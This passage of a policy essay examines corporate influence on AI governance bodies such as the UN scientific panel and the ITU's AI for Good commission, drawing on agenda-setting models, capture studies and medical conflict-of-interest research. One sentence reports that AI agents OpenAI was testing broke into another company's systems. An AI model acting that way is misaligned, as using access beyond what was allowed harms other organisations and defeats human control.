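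They also accused the panel of criticising developers for assessing themselves while taking many of its own claims about what AI can do from developers or organisations close to them. This is partly fair. The panel wrote, for example, that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code. Its only source was a post by Sundar Pichai on Google's blog, and the figure was presumably for Google alone. The panel also drew on Anthropic's own publications to describe the software flaws that an Anthropic model discovered. But many of the headline figures come from Epoch AI and METR, research groups that don't sell AI models. Most of the relevant evidence is inside companies, so the panel would have had little to report about the newest systems if it had refused to use any of it. It could still have marked which figures came from a developer.

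In their third objection, Tucker and colleagues asked why the panel had emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They observed that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, whom they did not name. Those members need not be company employees. The co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is known for his warnings about catastrophic risk. Several of the report's main claims, including the one about companies designing their own tests, cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, of which he is the first author. A ban on company staff would not stop academics from steering a panel towards their own subjects, which they can do as easily as executives can.

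The charge of neglect looks overstated. The preliminary report has long passages on sexual deepfakes, chatbots and suicide, children's rights, and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point in asking the panel to explain how it selected and ranked its topics. Readers could then judge whether the members had weighed the importance of catastrophic risk or simply written about what they knew best.

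Tucker and colleagues disclosed two ties in short notes at the end of the article. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's listed donors.

The panel does not appear to have replied publicly to the article. In September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Ahmed reported on the panel's ties to donors who had financed AI companies, but these concerned funding, not the members' employers. The same month, the panel published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which criticised safety practices after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has no employee on the panel, so a similar brief about Google or Meta would be a harder test of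 what the panel's company members can accept.

### A commission of chief executives

The ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, announced the AI for Good Global Commission on the day the scientific panel released its report. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Benioff told Axios that it would bring together people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and "represent communities" (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*). The commission first met in Geneva a week after the announcement.

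ITEdgeNews published the names of all 44 founding members. Of these, 27 come from companies and one runs GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators. Eight are presidents or ministers, six lead or represent intergovernmental organisations, and none comes from a university. The other two come from nonprofits. One chairs the B Team, a group of business leaders, and the other heads the Human Technology Foundation. Neither organisation is mainly a campaign group for the people AI might harm.

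Members who run or represent companies developing advanced AI include Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Manyika, Google's president for research, labs, technology and society. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of them depend on, is also a member. OpenAI, Meta and xAI are absent, as are the Chinese laboratories behind the best-known open models, although the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE has a seat. Any priorities the commission agrees on will therefore lack the support of some of the largest developers.

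Google, Microsoft and Salesforce each have people on both UN bodies. For example, Salesforce's chief scientist, Savarese, serves on the scientific panel as an individual, while its chief executive, Benioff, co-chairs the commission. This is not improper, and there is no sign that they coordinate. But Savarese may have to assess evidence on a subject about which Benioff has just signed a UN statement, which would be uncomfortable even if Savarese had promised to take no instructions.

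The *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* gives the commission's purpose as identifying practical ways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us*, members meet once a year and issue "calls to action", which combine shared priorities with specific projects. The commission has chosen three subjects: public trust, access to AI, and the use of AI to address global problems.

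Chief executives are well suited to some of a UN commission's work. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and the heads of Vodafone, Orange and MTN can decide to build networks, which professors cannot. Their companies would profit from public support for these networks, but the people they connected would still benefit. The scientific panel called for sustained dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists, and the commission could host part of it.

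In its work on trust, however, the commission plans to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI development, or how much governments should regulate and how much they should leave to companies. Most members run businesses that would bear the cost of regulation. The strategic overview and the *About Us* page contain no rule on declarations of interest, recusal or voting. Readers are unlikely to overlook the corporate interests of such prominent members, so the greater risk is that the members' agreed position will circulate as the UN's view.

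### The open letter and the ITU's response

On July 9, more than 45 organisations and individuals asked the ITU to change the commission's make-up, according to *Calling for meaningful civil society participation in the AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). The signatories included ECNL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the UN's scientific panel, signed as an individual. An employee sent to the panel as a delegate might have needed permission to criticise another UN body in this way.

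ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* politely objected to the "apparent absence" of meaningful representation for civil society and academics, but did not ask for any company to leave. The signatories reminded the ITU that for more than two decades it has helped carry forward the World Summit on the Information Society, which established that companies and governments should not settle internet policy between themselves. They wrote that international bodies too often invite civil society to comment after others have set the priorities.

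They asked for civil society and academics to be able to take part in the commission, and for the ITU to create a regular way for them to inform the commission's work and to explain how the commission relates to the scientific panel and to the UN's annual intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Seats alone would not meet all three requests, since two or three campaigners among 27 executives could easily have no real influence. But if they had been members when the commission chose its subjects, they could at least have proposed others, such as workers' rights or compensation for people harmed by AI systems.

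The ITU does not appear to have published an answer to the letter. In August the AI for Good Global Commission said on its website that more commissioners would join and widen the range of "stakeholder perspectives". It did not promise seats to civil society or universities, and the wording may predate the letter. The commission has also said that its work will complement the scientific panel and the intergovernmental dialogue, without explaining what it would do if its members disagreed with the panel's findings.

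## How a company representative could shape an agenda, and what the evidence shows

The civil society groups that wrote to the ITU in July 2026 had no part in choosing the subjects of the AI for Good Global Commission, and seats granted later would not change that. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for influence over which questions a body takes up and which options it considers, as distinct from the vote on them.

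### Agenda-setting, capture, lobbying and persuasion

The classic account is Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Many of their colleagues measured power by who won contested decisions, but Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping issues from reaching a decision. Someone can do this by supporting values and procedures that confine public debate to issues "comparatively innocuous" to him (quoted in Hubert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power*).

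Bachrach and Baratz took one of their examples from New Haven, Connecticut, whose politics Robert Dahl had studied. Dahl concluded that a citizens' commission there had almost no power because it neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record would also fit a commission so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would want to fight. Dahl himself had noted the mayor's skill at estimating what the commission would support. The same ambiguity arises on any board where a company's director has never blocked anything.

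Capture occurs when a public-interest body shifts lastingly toward the interests of those it is meant to oversee or advise on, whereas agenda-setting is an activity. Writers usually trace the idea of capture to the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that industries generally obtain their own regulation and that it mainly serves their interests. He didn't use the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In the classic version of the theory, established firms welcome strict rules that keep competitors out. Later theories, reviewed in Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), cover other routes to influence, including jobs for former officials, selective information and threats.

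*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact definition of capture, which draws partly on Dal Bó. It requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that produced that outcome through a particular mechanism. A bad rule that no company influenced is therefore not capture, and neither is a company getting its way when the public benefits. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a 2013 book on preventing capture, say that it comes in degrees, so it is usually more sensible to ask how far industry has captured a body than whether it has.

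All of these writers had government in mind. The Partnership on AI cannot grant licences or impose fines, so a company that captured it would gain something less valuable, such as favourable guidance or silence on an awkward subject.

Lobbying is communication meant to influence a decision, and persuasion is changing someone's mind with reasons or evidence. Suppose a nonprofit is considering whether developers should publish how much electricity each model uses. A company lobbies if its policy staff ask the directors to vote no. It persuades if its engineers show that the proposed measurement would be misleading. It sets the agenda if its employee on the planning committee fills the year's programme with other work, so the directors never see the proposal. The nonprofit is captured if, after some years of this, it no longer considers anything that would cost large developers money. A company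 can lobby or persuade without a seat on the committee, but a seat makes it much easier to influence the programme.

### What control over proposals is worth

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much someone gains by controlling what others vote on. They modeled local referendums on public spending, in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal called the official the agenda setter and assumed she wants the largest budget she can get.

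Their reasoning also applies to a committee whose proposer wants weak rules. For example, five people might be deciding how strict a body's guidance should be, on a scale from 0 (no guidance, the status quo) to 10. Their ideal levels are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so the median member wants 5. The member who wants 2 works for a company and writes the proposal. Each member votes for whichever option is closer to their ideal.

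| Member's ideal | Distance from 0 | Distance from 2 | Distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the proposer) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

If the committee can only accept or reject the proposal, the proposer offers 2. It passes unanimously because all five members are closer to 2 than to 0, although four of them wanted something stricter. If members can amend the proposal, an amendment replacing 2 with 5 wins by four votes to one. No further amendment can pass, because the members at 5, 7 and 9 would vote down anything lower and those at 2, 4 and 5 would vote down anything higher. Control of the proposal therefore moves the outcome three points in the company's favor, though the minutes would show only a unanimous vote.

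The result depends heavily on the status quo, because a worse status quo makes the median member accept worse proposals. If the status quo is some level *q* below 5, the median member accepts any proposal at least as close to 5 as *q* is, which means anything from *q* to 10 − *q*. With *q* at 0, that range covers the whole scale, so the proposer can get 2. With *q* at 3, it runs from 3 to 7, so the proposer cannot get 2 and does best to leave things as they are. Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent, who wants as much as possible, would get 10 with *q* at 0 and 7 with *q* at 3.

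A later rule change in Oregon provided a test. Before 1987, school districts whose voters rejected a budget often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets. An AI committee that has published nothing on a subject and has only one draft to consider is in a similar position to Oregon voters before 1987. It can be more selective if a decent earlier edition stays in force.

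The model rests on strong assumptions. One person controls the proposal, knows what everyone wants and can't change the fallback. Members differ along a single scale, all vote once and don't trade favours. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Relaxing an assumption doesn't always help the voters, though. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the proposer make a series of proposals, each tailored to whatever the last vote left in place. Even though the voters look ahead and the proposer can't commit to future proposals, she still gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, provided the choice of policies is rich enough, as when members are dividing money among many uses.

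Helen King has nothing like this power at the Partnership on AI, where she is one director among many and the staff write the documents. A company employee comes closer to it when she writes a working group's only draft, or when a deadline forces members to choose between her text and none. A rule that every member must agree gives her a different advantage. A member who wants 2 will reject anything above 4, because it is further from her ideal than no guidance. She can therefore keep the result below the median without drafting anything. A representative whose employer prefers 0 has the easiest task, since she only has to keep the subject off the agenda.

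### The argument for concern

The case against giving company representatives seats has four premises.

1. A representative owes duties to her employer.
2. Her seat gives her a say over the agenda.
3. On some questions the body could take up, her employer's interest departs from the public's.
4. The body's existing rules do not cancel the effect.

If all four are true, the body will tend to do less on those questions than it otherwise would, even if no one acts in bad faith. This doesn't establish that a particular company caused a particular subject to disappear from the agenda.

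The first premise is true of any employee, but it leaves out her other loyalties. A director also owes loyalty to the organisation she directs. Responsibility staff also disagree with their employers, as DeepMind's did over their transfer to global affairs, and an executive who has lost an argument at work might welcome outside guidance that supports her position. This is the best reason to think that responsibility staff make better representatives than lobbyists, but it is weaker when the seat belongs to the company, because the company can send someone else. The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel by name, so they have more room to disagree.

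The second premise holds more for some seats than for others. The Partnership's directors approve its strategic framework, so King has a small say by herself, and the nine company directors together have a much larger one. Staff who plan the programme may also guess at what these directors would dislike, as New Haven's mayor may have guessed at what his commission would dislike.

Companies and the public often want the same thing, such as a reliable way to label AI-generated video, so the third premise applies less broadly than critics sometimes assume. A policy analyst whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some companies could sincerely make public health and safety a priority, and another expert observed that badly designed regulation is bad for business. Company and public interests are most likely to diverge where a recommendation would reduce sales, create legal liability or reveal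 something embarrassing. A body that works on many subjects will almost certainly consider a few such recommendations.

On the fourth premise, the Partnership's equal seats guard against a takeover by vote, and its rule against directors deciding the outcome of projects protects its findings. These safeguards do little, however, when nobody proposes a subject.

People who defend corporate seats usually accept much of this but reply that companies' knowledge justifies the seats. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency exchange that had sent several former senior officials, who had worked on preventing cybercrime, to a congressional hearing. The officials gave both useful information and points that suited the company. Legislators would have learned less by turning them away, but had no easy way to separate the two. Companies can share what they know without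 a seat, but a seat lets them propose studies of problems that outsiders have never heard of.

Even a body without power may be worth capturing, though a company with a limited budget will certainly court legislators first. Influencing a nonprofit costs little, and officials may treat what it produces as the view of the field. An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus," because governments are often very deferential to industry. A multi-stakeholder body's endorsement could carry more weight than a trade association's, since campaigners have apparently agreed to it too.

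The argument is therefore a reason to watch the agendas of such bodies, particularly on subjects that would cost their larger members money, but estimating the size of the effect requires evidence.

### What experts say about companies' methods

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and the management of information in nine. The status of executives and technical experts and influence through the media each came up in seven.

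These numbers show what informed people worry about, not how often companies use a method or how well it works. The table may have reminded interviewees of methods they would not otherwise have mentioned, and some interviewees were found through personal referrals. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

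The descriptions are more useful than the counts, because a company's representative could use many of the same methods on a board. One method is to define the problem. An interviewee described companies holding workshops for policymakers that presented certain harms from AI as the most important. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generators let people ignore military and police uses.

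Another way to shape an agenda is to choose what gets measured. The same researcher thought companies treated demographic variety in generated pictures as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, which left out effects on jobs and inequality. Companies can also move a dispute into technical detail. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, when the military always has more. A civil society group that came to discuss whether police should use a system may end up discussing error rates, where it has less to contribute.

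Companies can also shape the agenda by writing policies before legislators do. Interviewees feared that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the starting point for regulation. In terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the company has written the proposal, and legislators without a draft of their own compare it with having no regulation.

None of this is improper in itself. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation and technical discussion can both do good. The only proposal available can also be the best anyone could have written.

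### What the records of public debate show

One theory holds that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this theory on comments that Americans send to federal agencies. They studied 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 agencies, excluding mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

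Businesses cited less than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own material. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55 percent of all such citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

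This is good evidence against the version of the theory in which companies flood the public record with research, but weak evidence that companies lack influence. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any citation affected a rule, and they note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. The earlier studies they review disagree about whether commenting on proposed rules gives businesses disproportionate influence. The first studies found little sign that it did, while later ones with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had more influence on final rules. Comments also come late for agenda-setting, because an agency has already chosen its question by the time it asks the public.

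Congressional hearings come earlier, when legislators are still defining the problem. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must stay ahead of China's.

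She also noticed that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. In the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of helping to cure cancer one day but said current systems couldn't yet do so. In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Legislators who treat distant benefits as certain will find it harder to take a proposal to slow development seriously, and Blumenthal did dismiss the idea of a pause.

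Leach is less convincing on where the senators' ideas came from. She notes that an executive of the chip maker Nvidia said the AI genie is out of the bottle, and that Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But Booker used it in the first hearing and the executive in the third, so Booker can't have got it from that testimony. Academics also expressed some of the same ideas. The estimate that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call for a pause.

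Her count of witnesses is also unclear. She reports 21 people in her description of the method, but "ten of sixteen" from industry in her results, and she classes the professors Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly industry. Companies were clearly well represented, but transcripts can't show whether they gave senators these ideas or senators invited people who already shared them.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these studies. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, officials' moves into industry jobs and research sponsorship. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in a set of 100 news articles. The most common justification they recorded was that regulation stifles innovation.

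The list is a helpful guide to what to look for, but the total is easy to misread because Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. They count a company's lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not it succeeded, so some of the instances they count may not be capture as Wei and colleagues define it. The choice of articles also mattered. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from researchers' own discussions, but in 3 percent of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage.

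Applying the list also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. One of the researchers, Zeerak Talat, told the Scottish political magazine Holyrood that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence (*AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma*).

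### European standards and the code of practice

European committees are a closer comparison to an outside body because they write documents with legal effects. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The people who write the standard therefore decide much of what the law demands in practice. The code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar role for companies that develop large models.

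Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, has accused technology companies of weakening the European rules. Birhane and colleagues quote its conclusion, based on documents it obtained, that companies used "direct pressure, covert groups, tech-funded experts" to reduce safety obligations and sideline human rights concerns. Access to officials was also uneven. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry.

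Birhane and colleagues write that the code of practice was "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. If so, the successive drafts show when each change was made, but not why. The drafters might have softened a duty because a company objected, because a government did, or because they doubted that the AI Act supported it. Matching each deletion with the written comments that came before it could help separate these explanations. Companies were entitled to comment, so a stronger test of their influence would be to check whether the drafters accepted their comments more often than equally well-argued ones from civil society.

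Companies can reasonably answer complaints about how many of their employees sit on standards committees. Drafting a technical standard takes many hours, which companies can pay for and most campaign groups can't. Engineers who run tests for a living can also tell whether a proposed test is feasible. A count of company employees on a committee shows who had the opportunity to shape a standard, but an investigator would still have to find out how they used it.

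They might also gain from delay. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies could be deliberately delaying or disrupting the bodies that write AI standards. No other interviewee mentioned this suspected tactic. But it makes sense under Romer and Rosenthal's model, since a company that likes the fallback can keep it by prolonging the argument over the draft, without having to win.

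The best-documented European example concerns legislation. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI company Mistral. Wei and colleagues report that he then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. However, he was lobbying lawmakers from outside, so his case is weaker evidence of the danger of giving companies seats on standards committees than a similar account of a committee member would be.

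### Which way companies push

People who agree that companies shape the debate disagree about which way they push it. One view is that companies exaggerate the danger. If AI could cause a catastrophe, it seems reasonable to let only licensed developers build it, and today's largest companies could afford the licence. This is Stigler's theory applied to AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established firms, and he prefers general law, such as liability for harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that frontier companies could gain great power over a central AI regulator. It adds that doctors, lawyers and teachers might also want such a regulator to protect them from competition.

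Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that talk of safety helps companies avoid regulation. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, if a company publishes a long report on tests for dangerous capabilities, legislators may think it is already under control and see less need for binding rules on privacy or discrimination.

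Others think companies mostly play down the dangers. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One argued that developers had yet to make a commercial success of their products, but that is no longer a good reason for doubt. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant because training a model could cost billions of dollars, which alone keeps most competitors out. Leach's hearings partly fit the view that companies play down the dangers, as industry witnesses dwelt on benefits and on the risk of falling behind China. But Altman told senators that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world.

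These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can want strict rules on one subject and none on another. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may like laws that require what they already do, since these cost them little and force competitors to catch up. A developer that already tests its models for help with biological weapons could sincerely support a law requiring such tests but resist one requiring it to disclose its training data. Its representative on an outside board would seem to promote or obstruct safety depending on the subject under discussion.

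The staffer's suggestion is also easier to check than a general claim about fear or reassurance. If it is right, bodies with many company members should produce guidance that closely follows those members' existing practice. Whether a body's priorities suggest industry influence also depends on the direction in which companies are assumed to push. A panel that emphasises catastrophic risk, as critics say the UN's does, would serve industry on the first view and resist it on the third, so the emphasis alone is not evidence of either.

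Companies also make accusations of capture, which is one reason to treat all such accusations with care. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these corporate complaints, which serve the complainants' own interests. An investor in small AI companies has as much reason to call a licensing scheme capture as a large developer has to call it a safety measure.

### What would count as proof

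The most convincing evidence would be records showing that a subject was dropped after a company's director objected to it. Suppose the minutes of a planning meeting listed a study of how developers treat the workers who label their data. A month later, the director wrote to the staff that the study would be unhelpful, and the next draft of the programme left it out. These records would establish the order of events, but an investigator would still have to rule out ordinary reasons for the omission, such as a lack of money or another organisation already doing the work. Testimony from the staff member who removed the study would help, particularly if it matched the documents.

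The studies by Wei, Tran, Leach, Birhane and their colleagues were not designed to find such a case. They asked experts for their opinions, counted citations, and sorted testimony and news reports. None followed a subject through an outside body's planning. Access Now did not report such a case in its letter when it left the Partnership on AI in 2020, though it had the experience and motive to do so. The clearest documented example of a company suppressing unwelcome work is still Google's order to Timnit Gebru to withdraw her paper or remove Google employees' names from it, but that happened inside the company, where Google needed nobody else's agreement.

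The lack of a record is weak evidence that a company had no influence, for the reason Bachrach and Baratz gave. If staff expect a company to object to a proposal, they may never write it down, and the company's director may not know that she has had any effect. But a theory that treats every silence as a sign of power cannot be disproved, so anyone who suspects this kind of influence should say in advance what pattern it would produce. For example, a body might avoid subjects that could harm its funders' interests while comparable bodies without those funders take them up, or its programme might change soon after a large company joins or leaves.

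The Partnership's lack of research on the power of large technology companies fits the first pattern, but it may have an innocent explanation. The Partnership's planning papers from before October 2020 could help settle this by showing whether anyone proposed the subject and who spoke against it.

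## Rules that limit corporate influence, and what they cost

An organisation can adopt rules to prevent a company from shaping its agenda without first proving that this has happened. Medicine has had such rules for decades, because drug companies pay for much of the research that doctors and regulators rely on. Medical researchers have also measured the effects of company money much more carefully than anyone has in AI governance.

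### What company money does to medical research

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The review was for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of values that fit the data, were 1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

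The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The standard checks also can't show whether a company chose a comparison that its product was likely to win, which would be a form of agenda-setting.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. Because the drugs were the same, this difference can't be explained by companies sponsoring trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in. Part of the reason was publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration,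 announcing a trial before its results exist, may help. An AI body that published its list of planned studies would gain a similar protection, since outsiders would notice if one never appeared.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal studies of a class of cholesterol drugs and found larger benefits in the studies without company funding. Company-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), but that difference could be due to chance.

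Committees that write treatment guidelines are a closer comparison to an AI panel than clinical trials are, but the evidence about them is weaker. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which conflicts of interest made a favourable recommendation 1.26 times as likely, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data are consistent with a large effect or with none. Committee members have to persuade their colleagues, while a sponsor can influence a trial at every stage from design to publication.

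### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is usually the first remedy people propose for a conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure on 147 students who guessed the value of jars of coins. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely and knew each held between $10 and $30.

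One group of advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate. Two other groups earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and in one of these groups a note under the advice disclosed this incentive to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
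|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, and estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The average guess in the last column looks accurate only because students tended to undervalue the jars, and the inflated advice partly corrected this. Individual guesses were further off. The fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

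A second experiment, with 261 people, involved houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 on average when nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,000 when they disclosed it themselves. A direct replication has since found the same effect on advisers, but not the effect on the guesses of the people they advise.

The researchers propose two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given a warning. Disclosure can also pressure people to follow the advice. In a later experiment by the same group, people chose between two dice rolls, one with prizes worth more than twice as much as the other's. Some advisers profited only if people chose the worse roll. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports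 that when these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 percent of people complied if the conflict was not disclosed and 81 percent if it was. People trusted the advice less after disclosure but didn't want to imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were better able to resist when they could decide in private, which is also a reason for a board to ask a director with a conflict to leave before it votes.

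Later work qualifies these findings. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put clients first. Other experiments found that disclosure helped when people got feedback on earlier advice or could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments often made it unrealistically obvious that an adviser was lying, whereas real conflicts mostly cause unintentional bias when the right answer is unclear.

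Like Sah's professionals, a responsibility executive has norms to live up to, but her board usually faces the kind of unclear questions that Cain and Banker describe. Disclosure is still worth requiring, mainly because her colleagues can't apply any other rule to a conflict they don't know about.

### What each rule prevents

| Rule | What it makes harder | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
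| Itemised public declarations | Hiding shares, grants or a new manager | Bias that everyone knows about |
| Recusal | Arguing or voting on a matter that affects one's employer | Persuading colleagues beforehand |
| Pooled or unearmarked funding | Paying only for convenient projects | Threatening to stop paying |
| Limits on company seats | Outvoting everyone else | Persuasion, and ties between companies and the other members |
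| Public agendas and minutes | Quietly dropping a subject | Keeping it from reaching the agenda |
| Open submission of topics | Being the only one who can propose work | Rejecting or delaying other people's proposals |
| Published dissent | Blocking a finding by withholding agreement | Weakening the finding with a footnote |
| Waiting periods between jobs | Going straight from a company to judging it, or the reverse | Influence from current employees and old friends |
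| Full exclusion | Any influence from inside | Lobbying, allies and rival forums |

Public agendas and open submission do the most to get neglected subjects discussed, but an organisation needs both. Suppose a group representing data labellers proposes a study of their working conditions. If the staff publish every proposal and the board must give a written reason for each rejection, a company director can still argue against the study, but she can't keep others from learning that it was proposed. An organisation could do this with a web page and a few hours of staff time each month.

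A rule that allows published dissent is most useful to bodies that work by consensus, because when one member refuses to agree, the others can print her objection and go ahead.

Equal seats, like those at the Partnership on AI, don't limit how much money a nonprofit director's own organisation gets from AI companies. Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a similar gap. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the agency has tried to curb conflicts of interest among scientific members but has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies.

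Rules also need someone to enforce them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* looked at 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts of interest. Twenty-five of them had published a guideline for which most committee members disclosed financial ties to companies, such as payments.

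### How medicine and climate science handle interests

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has the strictest of these systems. Its current policy, European Medicines Agency (2024), took effect in May 2025. It bars anyone who works for a drug company or owns shares in one from the agency's scientific work, although diversified and independently managed investment funds don't count. Former drug company employees face restrictions for three years and can't chair a scientific committee during that time. The agency publishes each expert's declaration and CV, and its committee minutes record who had to recuse themselves and from what.

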